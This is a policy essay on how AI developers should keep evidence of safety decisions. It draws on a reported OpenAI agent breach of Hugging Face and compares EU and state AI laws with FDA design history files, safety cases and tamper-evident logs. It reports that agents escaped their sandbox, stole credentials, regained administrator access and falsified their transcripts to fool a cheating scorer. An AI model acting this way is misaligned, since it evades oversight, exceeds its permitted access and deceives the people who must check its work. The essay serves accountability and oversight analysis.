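The original plan was a single two-day visit. By the end of that visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts later turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

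The investigators then tested how complete the larger collection was by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to transcripts. For 93 messages, they found the exact action that had posted each one. For six more, they found the agent that had probably written each one. From this they estimated that the collection contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

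The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check for cheating. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the record show a different command or result from the real one. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out more skilful ones. If they had stopped after two days, their published report would not have included this finding.

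OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. The graders and monitors may read a different log, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The two reports agree that the agents were mainly trying to fool automated checks and only rarely people.

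OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct when every action happened with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An automatic timestamp on each action would have been much better evidence of which agent discovered something first.

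Hugging Face had its own record of the attack, which OpenAI's agents did not write. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Each company could therefore check its account against the other's evidence.

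### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software repository in which agents had set up an earlier message board. They saw no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical step. It also says it preserved the old repository's storage, so the missing messages may still exist.

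OpenAI copied the surviving message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed much of its content, but could not rule it out.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

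The published evidence is thinnest on what OpenAI's own staff knew and decided. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, after a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, added restrictions and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

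Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It adds that in early July the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. But OpenAI's responders had identified the board on 27 June. OpenAI's report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, what they told their superiors, or who approved the restart.

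An outsider can therefore read an agent's reasons for joining the attack, sometimes word for word, but cannot read why people let the tests continue. The obvious evidence of those people's reasons would be the tickets and messages from 27 June to 7 July, which correspond to the engineer's chat message in the invented example. No public account establishes whether those records survive.

OpenAI also revised its public statements, later adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach argues that a dated correction is useful because it preserves what a company knew at each stage. Keeping superseded versions of a technical file serves the same purpose.

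### What EU law required OpenAI to keep

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law and AI, confirms that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but expresses less certainty that the Act's Article 55 duty to report serious incidents required OpenAI to do so.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the breach, and LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. In its guidelines, the European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The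 Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches that result directly or indirectly from a model's involvement.

A second difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The Act applies more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, two days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that once Sol's involvement had triggered the duty to report, the report had to cover the unreleased model too.

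If the breach was a serious incident, the Code's five-year rule applies. OpenAI would have to keep material about the attack, which ended on 13 July 2026, until at least 13 July 2031, and its report of 26 August until at least 26 August 2031. This is the clearest retention period in any AI law or code that bears on the breach, but the Code is voluntary. It is unclear whether the rule covers every transcript and board entry or only the more relevant ones.

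The retention rule depends on the same contested definition of "serious incident" as the reporting duty. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. A company that decides an event is not a serious incident will probably also conclude that it has no duty to keep the evidence for five years.

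### Whether the breach was reportable in the states

California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were not, but they define a critical safety incident in the same words. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied that definition to the breach a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Three of the four kinds of incident require physical injury or enormous damage, so they do not fit the breach. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, has three elements that the breach might meet.

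- **Deception.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified transcripts have since made this element easier to prove, although the agents were trying to deceive a scorer and seldom considered the people behind it.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack an assigned target. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, because nobody designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
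- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest element, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A prosecutor could now quote OpenAI's own description of the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape", but that is still some distance from showing a higher risk of mass casualties.

The definition also requires that the model be a frontier model. LawAI points out that public data does not show whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the internal model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two may fall on the same side of the threshold, but "scale" could refer to the size of the model rather than the amount of computation used to train it.

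OpenAI probably had a reasonable argument that it need not report the breach to California. If it did have to report the breach and discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. New York's 72-hour rule would have required a report by about 23 July. The outside investigators learned of the falsified transcripts, which are the best evidence of deception, only after both dates. California allows developers to amend their reports but does not require them to.

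The report could also have been very short. None of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to keep the transcripts or the message board. California's five-year rule for redacted text probably does not apply either, because it covers documents that the act requires a developer to publish, and OpenAI published its technical report voluntarily.

### LaRoche's forensic gap

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that the three state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The text of the statutes supports this reading. Even the annual audit in Illinois would not resolve this, because it does not cover the duty to report incidents.

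Ordinary law already protects evidence that still exists when a lawsuit becomes foreseeable. By 20 July, OpenAI knew that its agents might have broken into a company that had gone to the police. A lawsuit was foreseeable, so OpenAI had to suspend routine deletion of relevant records, including staff messages. Anyone who destroyed records to obstruct a federal investigation would have risked prosecution. The on-call staff had given their advice 23 days earlier, on 27 June. Under the invented company's 90-day schedule, a message from that day would still have existed and the company would have had to save it, but under a 14-day schedule it would have been deleted on 11 July.

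This protection weakens the longer an incident goes undiscovered. Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI had every reason to start preserving records within the week. If nobody outside a company knows about an incident for months, the company may not expect a lawsuit, and its routine deletion can lawfully continue. LawAI mentions a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal that came to light later than the Hugging Face breach, and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the portal breach to the AI Office.

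A second reply is that OpenAI preserved and shared a great deal without any state requiring it to. It kept the old repository's storage, copied the message board, moved the main model's weights to restricted storage and invited the investigators back twice. But another company could lawfully offer less, and OpenAI itself decided which dates and questions the investigators could examine, which did not include its own decisions.

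Cost is a weaker objection. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, but if the average were 5 million tokens of four bytes each, all 1,300 transcripts would take up about 26 gigabytes. A better reason for caution is that the material contains stolen credentials and working methods of attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a key that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. Evidence of this kind has to go into isolated storage that no agent can reach.

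Containing a breach can also destroy evidence. After the July alert, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding its storage. That was sensible security practice, but OpenAI does not state whether it copied the disks first. A law could require developers to copy the disks before repairing anything, with an exception for urgent danger.

Executive Order N-9-26 directs a California agency to recommend amendments to the state's law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like this one. LawAI proposes counting a model's circumvention of its developer's controls as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, and requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Under LawAI's proposal, OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence would probably have begun by 5 July, when responders found the repository compromised, and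 arguably on 27 June.

The proposal doesn't define "evidence" or say when the five years begin. If developers took the word to mean only machine records, they would keep the agents' transcripts but could delete the on-call staff's messages. LawAI's separate proposal to let the state compel records and testimony would help, since an official could ask the staff why they had let the run continue.

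## Design history files in medical device law

Since the late 1990s, American medical device makers have had to keep a design history file, a collection of records showing that they developed a device according to an approved plan. The file contains dated results and approvals with people's names on them. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face breach lacks this kind of evidence about the staff who let the tests continue.

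### Who signs what

Until February 2026, section 820.30 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules set out the steps (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). It covered all devices in the FDA's two higher risk classes and some in the lowest class, including any that run on software.

| Step | What the company had to do | Who approved it or took part |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Describe the work and assign responsibility for it | The company approved the plan and its updates |
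| Input | Write down what the device must do for its users and patients | A designated person signed and dated it |
| Output | Produce the design itself, such as drawings and software, with criteria for accepting it | The person approving it signed and dated it |
| Review | Examine the design at planned stages | All the functions concerned, plus someone not directly responsible for that stage |
| Verification | Check that the output meets the input | The file named the testers |
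| Validation | Check that units from early production suit their users, in real or simulated use | The file named the testers |
| Transfer | Turn the design into production specifications | No role specified |
| Changes | Document, test and approve each change before making it | Usually the function that approved the original document |

A separate section required a dated signature on every document the rules called for, including the plan. The file could contain the records or refer to them, so it might be little more than an index.

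### An infusion pump alarm

An infusion pump pushes fluid, such as a painkiller, into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube is blocked, the patient stops getting the drug, so the pump has to warn a nurse. Suppose a company's first draft of the design input requires the alarm to sound within 30 seconds of a blockage.

That requirement is incomplete. The pump detects a blockage from rising pressure, and the pressure rises more slowly when the pump runs slowly. If the pump has to push another 0.5 millilitres into the tube before the pressure reaches the alarm level, the delay depends on the flow:

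- At 60 millilitres an hour, 0.5 ÷ 60 hours = 30 seconds
- At 5 millilitres an hour, 0.5 ÷ 5 hours = 6 minutes

The rules required a procedure for resolving incomplete or ambiguous requirements. The team rewrites this requirement to allow 45 seconds at the higher rate and 8 minutes at the lower, and adds that the alarm must reach 65 decibels at one metre. The head of clinical engineering signs the revised requirement on 3 March.

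The output includes the pressure level in the software, the speaker's specification and the acceptance criteria for both. At the design review in May, an engineer from another product team asks whether the alarm is still loud enough when the battery is low. Nobody knows, so the review ends with an instruction to test it.

For verification, a technician clamps the tubes of 20 pumps. Every alarm sounds in time, but on a nearly empty battery the alarms reach only 58 decibels. The file now records the failed test, its date and method, and the technician's name. The company changes the power supply, approves the change and repeats the test, and the alarms reach 67 decibels.

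During validation, ten nurses try pumps from the first production batch in a simulated ward, and four mistake the alarm for the one on the heart monitor. The pump meets every existing requirement, but none calls for a distinctive alarm sound, so the company adds that requirement and repeats the earlier steps. The production specifications then include the speaker's part number and a sound test for each pump. When the supplier stops making that speaker two years later, the replacement counts as a design change, and the company has to test and approve it before using it.

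If a patient is later harmed because nobody heard the alarm, an investigator can find out who approved 65 decibels, see that the company knew about the battery problem before release, and check whether the fix worked. The investigator might not find out that a sales manager had argued against the second ward test, because the rules required the company to record the results of a design review but not the arguments made in it.

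The same limit would apply to the engineer in the hypothetical AI company. The file would include a failed verification test under her name, but it would not include her chat message.

### Why the United States adopted the rule

The FDA's first manufacturing rules for devices, issued in 1978, did not include design controls. In January 1990, the agency published an evaluation of recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, which attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls to design faults. That November, Congress gave the FDA authority over design in the Safe Medical Devices Act, and the agency added design controls to its rules in 1996, as FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) recounts.

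The 44% figure is decent evidence that inspecting factories was not enough, since a device made exactly to a flawed design is still flawed. It is weaker evidence for broader claims, because it counts only problems that led to a recall and leaves out defects that nobody noticed. The agency that assigned the causes also wanted more control over design. Because the figure predates the rule, it can't show whether the rule worked, let alone whether the records helped or only the testing did.

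According to BONEZONE's *Design Controls*, a study of software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991 attributed more than 90% of software-related device failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production. A high share is to be expected, because computers copy software exactly. Manufacturing therefore rarely introduces faults, and almost any software fault counts as a design error. The same is true of an AI model's weights, so inspecting how a developer copies its model to its servers would reveal little about whether the model is safe.

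Manufacturers disliked the change at first. An article in BONEZONE recalls that the industry could not believe the government was going to invade the creative part of its research, and adds that the government never really intended to. The FDA gave companies a one-year grace period after the rule took effect.

### How long the file lasts

The old rule, section 820.180 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), required a company to keep its records for the "design and expected life of the device", and in any case for at least two years after releasing it for sale.

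On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of its own text with ISO 13485, an international quality management standard for device makers. The new retention rule is close to the old one. It requires companies to keep records for at least the lifetime of the device "as defined by the organization", or as other regulations specify, but never for less than two years from release. In a forum post, *Control of Records Retention Time as per ISO13485*, vijaygaddan quotes this wording and asks whether a company moving premises may shred some kinds of record after two years. The standard sets two years as a minimum for every record, not as an alternative to the lifetime rule for less important ones.

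Letting the company define the device's lifetime is a weakness. If it sets a pump's lifetime at seven years and hospitals use the pump for twelve, the company can discard the file while patients still depend on the pump.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation instead requires a manufacturer to keep the technical documentation for a fixed period of ten years after it places the last device of that design on the market, or fifteen for an implant. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, finds that the EU's periods are generally longer than those in the standard. Suppose a company sells its pump in both markets from 1 March 2028 to 1 March 2036 and defines its lifetime as seven years.

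| Rule | The company may discard the file after |
|---|---|
| US rule, counting the lifetime from the first pump | 1 March 2035 |
| US rule, counting the lifetime from the last pump | 1 March 2043 |
| EU device rule | 1 March 2046 |
| EU AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, if it applied to the same dates | 1 March 2038 |

The US rule is better read as counting from the last pump, because counting from the first would let the company discard the file a year before the last sale. The EU device rule avoids this ambiguity by counting from the last unit. It also suits AI better than the AI Act's own formula, because developers may offer a model for years. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has no last unit, but it could count from the day it withdraws the model. For the invented AI company, ten years from withdrawal would end on 1 March 2040.

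### What else changed in 2026

The ISO 13485 equivalent of the design history file is the design and development file, which must contain or refer to all the records needed to show compliance with the design requirements. The FDA considers the two files much the same. It also confirms that approving a document, where the standard requires it, means signing and dating it. The agency had proposed a broader signature rule but dropped it after companies objected that it seemed to cover every record. A company that stores records away from the site being inspected must produce them for the FDA within a working day or two. Companies do not have to rewrite their old files to match the new terms.

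The change in inspectors' access to audit reports matters more. Device makers must audit their own quality systems. Under the old rule, inspectors could not demand the reports of those audits, of supplier audits or of management reviews. They could only ask an executive to certify in writing that the company had done the audits and reviews, with their dates, and had made any necessary corrections. Since February 2026, inspectors may read the reports, including those written before the change, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026).

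Several companies warned the FDA that audit reports would become less complete or less useful without the exception. The FDA replied that regulators in other countries could already read the reports, and that its own inspectors had long had access to much of the underlying data, such as complaints. This reasonably answers concerns about the burden on companies but leaves open whether auditors will write less frankly.

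It is not entirely clear how often inspectors will open these reports. At an online town hall on 1 April, the FDA (2026) said inspectors are expected to review the audit process in certain comprehensive inspections and in inspections before approval of a high-risk device. In other inspections, whether they review it depends on what they find. For example, if a design fault had led to a major recall, they might look at how the company audited its design work. RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* reports an official's view that inspectors need a reason to look, while a lawyer on the same panel called the new access a "huge change".

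Device law also requires companies to record why they did not report a problem, a duty that California and New York do not impose on AI developers. If a company corrects or recalls a device and decides it need not tell the FDA, it must write down its justification and have a designated person review it. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the company must keep that record for two years beyond the device's expected life, even if it no longer makes the device.

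Breaking the record rules is also more serious for a device maker. Under eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), a device is "adulterated" if its maker fails to comply with any applicable requirement. Federal law prohibits the sale of adulterated devices, so a missing required record can make the device illegal to sell.

### An algorithmic design history file

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed borrowing the design history file for AI. Most of them worked at Google. Their framework is for a company's own audit team, which examines a system before launch in five stages:

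1. Scoping. The auditors ask what the system is for and whom it might harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping. They record who worked on the system and interview them, and begin a list of the ways it could fail.
3. Artifact collection. They gather the documents that the engineers should have produced, such as descriptions of the model and its training data.
4. Testing. They try to make the system fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
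5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on what to fix.

The resulting documents go into an "algorithmic design history file", accompanied by a summary report. One purpose of the file is "enabling the reconstruction of key decisions and events" during development.

The framework differs from the medical original in two ways that weaken it as evidence. The FDA's file shows whether a company followed its plan and the law, whereas this one shows whether the company followed its own ethical values, which it can write vaguely. And when documents are missing, the auditors may write them afterwards or require the engineers to do so. This is sensible for improving a product before launch, but much less useful to an outsider trying to learn what the engineers believed at the time, especially if the file does not mark which documents were written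 late.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the framework with two hypothetical projects. A photo booth that detects smiles can go ahead after retraining on more diverse data and changes to the product. A tool that screens families for child abuse may have to be delayed or cancelled, because its errors could separate a family or leave a child in danger. These examples make the method clear, but they can't show that it would stop a real company from launching a product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit.

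Lawmakers and AI developers have since taken up parts of the idea. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires signed and dated test reports for high-risk systems. When Meta released its OPT language models in 2022, it also published the logbook of its largest training run, in which engineers noted hardware failures, restarts and changes of settings as they happened. The logbook shows that a team can keep a running record of a large training run, but it mostly concerns keeping the run going and does not record anyone approving the model as safe.

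### A file for a training run

A frontier developer could fill in most of the medical steps.

| Step | Infusion pump | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 65 decibels at one metre | Switches off monitoring software in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test tasks |
| Output | Speaker specification and software | The weights, with the code, data list and settings that produced them |
| Verification | Sound measurement | 3,000 test tasks on those exact weights |
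| Validation | Nurses in a simulated ward | People doing realistic work with the finished product, including its tools and safeguards |
| Transfer | Production specifications | A check that the version on the company's servers behaves like the one it tested |
| Change | A new speaker | New data halfway through training, further fine-tuning or a different safeguard |

The requirement determines the number of test tasks. If the model's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, and the tasks were independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tasks would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Finding no failures would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate was lower. At that same rate, the chance of seeing at most two failures is about 42%, so a result with two failures would not show that the model met the requirement.

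At the invented company, the engineer's manager could settle the matter of her two failures with a telephone call. If the company had signed this requirement before training, and the failures had occurred in those tests, he would have had to get the model fixed and retested or find someone to sign a weaker requirement in February 2028. An investigator could have read about either choice in the file.

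The comparison with medical devices is weakest for design outputs. An engineer can tell from a drawing whether an alarm circuit should meet its requirement. Nobody can reliably do the same from a model's billions of weights, because training produces them without anyone specifying what each one does. A model's file therefore has to rely more heavily on tests than a pump's does, and the quality of those tests limits its value.

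### Uses, surprises and updates

Validation means checking that a device suits its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm can be used to identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. The FDA's approach would put most of the burden on whoever chose the use. The FDA requires makers of finished devices to follow its rules, but only encourages makers of components, including software, to do so. If a pump company built its alarm on a frontier model, the pump company would need a design history file and would have to assess the model's developer as a supplier, but the developer would not need a file.

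That division of labour makes less sense for dangers that the model brings to every product. A developer can still write requirements for what its model must not do for any customer, such as helping to make a biological weapon or disabling monitoring. These would be design inputs that are not tied to an intended use. They would cover catastrophic risks fairly well but would be rather poor at covering ordinary errors, such as bad medical advice.

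A second difficulty is that developers discover some of a model's capabilities only after training it, whereas a pump does not develop unexpected functions. The company can add each late discovery to the file as a new, dated requirement, much as device makers update their risk analysis when they find new hazards. But a company that has already seen a bad result could write the new requirement so that the model passes. The dates would at least let an investigator see whether the result or the requirement came first.

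Frequent updates are harder to fit into a design history file. After replacing a speaker, the pump company has to retest the alarm but probably not the motor. AI models are harder to divide into parts that can be tested separately. Raji and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this problem "Change Anything Change Everything". Fine-tuning a model to sound friendlier might also make it more willing to answer a dangerous question, so a developer can't safely test only what it meant to change. Repeating every test for every weekly update would cost a lot, and a developer under pressure would be tempted to call most updates too small to need retesting.

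Since December 2022, US federal law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a medical device. In its December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI software, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

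Suppose the pump used a small AI model to spot blockages earlier. The plan might allow the company to retrain the model every three months on new hospital data. The company could release the new version only if it caught at least 98% of the blockages in a fixed set of recordings and raised no more false alarms than the previous version. The plan would not cover an update that gave the pump a new purpose, such as choosing the dose.

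A frontier developer could adopt the same method by sorting its updates into kinds in advance and deciding which tests each kind must pass. An investigator could then compare this dated commitment with what the developer did. The method would work well for routine updates, but not for a new training run whose results nobody can predict. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the product goes on sale and can refuse it. In California, New York and Illinois, no official approves a frontier model or its updates before release, so a developer there would set the pass marks for its own updates.

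## Proposals for audit trails of safety decisions

A design history file for an AI model would contain the tests the model failed and the names of the people who approved the results, but the developer could leave out who argued against the release and why it went ahead anyway. Researchers, campaigners and OpenAI have proposed records that would include more of this information.

### What the proposals would have developers record

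*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) defines an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially also in its design and testing. The trail could run from a company's decision about what problem the system should solve to the analysis of an accident. The paper cites the flight data recorders on commercial aircraft as a precedent, although these are closer to event logs because they record what the aircraft did but not why the airline let it take off.

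"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that standards bodies work with universities and industry to write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and publish them free of charge. It does not specify what the trails should contain, because making a trail more complete or harder to tamper with also makes it less efficient. Its most useful idea for recording decisions is traceability, which means linking each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. If a company links its requirements this way, a manager cannot drop a monitoring failure from the final report without leaving a requirement that has no test result.

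The working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Like SB 53, these recommendations mostly concern the information that reaches outsiders.

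*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) asks more directly for developers to record their reasons. It proposes that the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, require "transparent documentation of risk trade-off decisions and their rationale". It also proposes that developers document unexpected capabilities throughout development, which would cover the engineer's discovery even if it was accidental.

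A voluntary guide can have legal effects, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is customary. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could reason similarly about a developer that kept no record of its release decisions, though it would not have to treat NIST's guide as the standard.

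Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that opposes using SB 53 as a national model, has proposed giving the federal government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models. Its October 2026 framework would require companies to disclose this use, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group had already proposed such disclosures in August.

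*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's August 2026 plan, would require developers to file a confidential report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The plan would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. They would report the share of computing that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that people examine. For example, if AI agents made 50,000 changes to a company's code in a quarter and staff examined 1,000 of them, the company would report a review rate of 2%.

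These figures are relevant to identifying who made a decision. If an agent designed a safety test, ran it and summarised the result, an investigator may find no employee who can explain why the test left something out. The filings would at least show how common that situation was, though they would not explain any particular release.

ARI's plan would penalise developers that fail to retain the required internal records or knowingly make false statements. It would protect developers that correct their own mistakes in good faith, and no developer would be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. The plan doesn't specify how many years developers must keep the records.

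### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, applies the idea to the most capable models and starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

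The invented company might have claimed that its model would not cause serious damage by disabling customers' monitoring software. It could have supported the claim with two arguments:

- The model rarely tries to disable monitoring. The evidence is a set of 3,000 test tasks.
- If it does try, a second monitor that it cannot reach will stop it. The evidence is a series of staged attacks.

The engineer's finding counts against the first argument, so the company would have to answer the finding or rely on the second argument. After an accident, an investigator could see which argument had failed. A folder of test reports would be less helpful because it would not show how the company got from the results to its conclusion.

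On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The paper treats full safety cases as a distant goal because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

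OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them and installing an alert system that can call staff and pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They do not cover deployment.

Recording decisions during training matters because a company can cause harm without releasing anything. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious run need not stop. A duty that applied only to releases would not have covered that decision. OpenAI's proposal might not cover it either, because the run was a cybersecurity test.

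*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, says the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The practice is voluntary, but OpenAI could make it enforceable in California by committing in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under California and EU law, to keep a record of every review.

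Like a Model Report under the EU Code of Practice, a safety case is unlikely to present a colleague's objection at full strength.

### A record of one release decision

A company could supplement the safety case with a one-page record of each decision. The record below is for the invented company, assuming that it had set a limit on monitoring failures before testing and that both failures occurred in the 3,000 planned tasks. The last column covers California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk.

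| Field | Entry | Already required by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Release the model on 1 March 2028, or wait until we know why it switched off the monitoring software? | No |
| Evidence seen | Test report 14 (2 failures in 3,000 tasks), engineer's note of 10 February, report on the second monitor, hash of the tested weights | Partly. The EU requires evaluation results and California a summary, but neither requires a list of what the decision-maker read |
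| Threshold | Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, with 95% confidence, which means no failures in 3,000. Set on 3 January. Not met | Partly. The EU requires evaluation criteria, and California requires thresholds for catastrophic capabilities |
| Dissent | The engineer: "We don't know the cause. Wait 30 days." | No |
| Decision-maker | Chief technology officer, by name | No |
| Decision and reason | Release. The second monitor caught both failures | No, except as a commitment by signatories of the EU Code of Practice |
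| Conditions | Business customers only. Withdraw the model if the second monitor misses a failure. Review within 60 days | No, with a similar exception |
| Date | Signed on 25 February 2028 at 16:40 | No. California requires the release date |

Existing law mostly covers the technical fields. An outsider could learn from the required documents what the company tested and roughly how well the model did, but not that the chief technology officer approved a model that missed its threshold, or that the engineer asked for a delay.

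The engineer should write her own entry, because a manager's summary might turn "we don't know the cause" into "some questions remain". If nobody objects, everyone at the review should sign a statement that reads "none". Anyone who had objected would then have to sign a false statement or insist that the objection be recorded.

Some states give staff other ways to object. Tam's *United States* describes a Connecticut law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protections. Internal reporting can bring a warning to senior staff, but the decision record would also show whether the person who approved the release had read the warning.

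The hash in the evidence field identifies the exact model the company tested. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one they are using, or that a transcript is complete. An auditor with access to the released weights could compute their hash and compare it with the one in the record. The company should also record hashes of its safeguards and standing instructions to the model, since changing either can change how the product behaves.

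### A log that reveals alterations

A company could later edit a record it regrets. OpenAI's guidelines suggest write-once storage, which lets staff add files but not change them. That prevents accidental edits, but outsiders still have to trust whoever controls the storage. A hash chain lets an outsider detect an alteration without holding the records.

The hash of each entry depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

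h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the resulting hash. The company uses the chain as follows:

1. It chooses a public starting value, h(0).
2. It writes the first entry and combines it with h(0) to compute h(1).
3. It combines each new entry with the latest hash to compute the next one.
4. It sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, who notes the date of receipt.
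5. When somebody later wants to check the log, they recompute every hash from the beginning and compare the last one with the outsider's copy.

A toy hash function that uses only the main number in each entry makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The hash starts at 0. For each entry, the function multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds 7 times the new number, divides the total by 97 and keeps the remainder.

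| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after someone changes entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 January: limit set at 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2. 10 February: tests find 2 failures | 2, changed to 0 | 84 | 70 |
| 3. 14 February: engineer asks for 30 days' delay | 30 | 80 | 37 |
| 4. 25 February: release approved, review within 60 days | 60 | 56 | 14 |

For the second entry, the original calculation is 10 × 7 + 7 × 2 = 84. For the third, it is 10 × 84 + 7 × 30 = 1,050, which leaves a remainder of 80 when divided by 97. The company sends the final value, 56, to the regulator on 25 February.

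Suppose a manager changes "2 failures" to "0 failures" in 2030. If he leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the second one will get 70 instead of 84. If he recalculates every later hash, the log will look consistent but end in 14, and the change can be detected only because the regulator's outside copy still shows 56.

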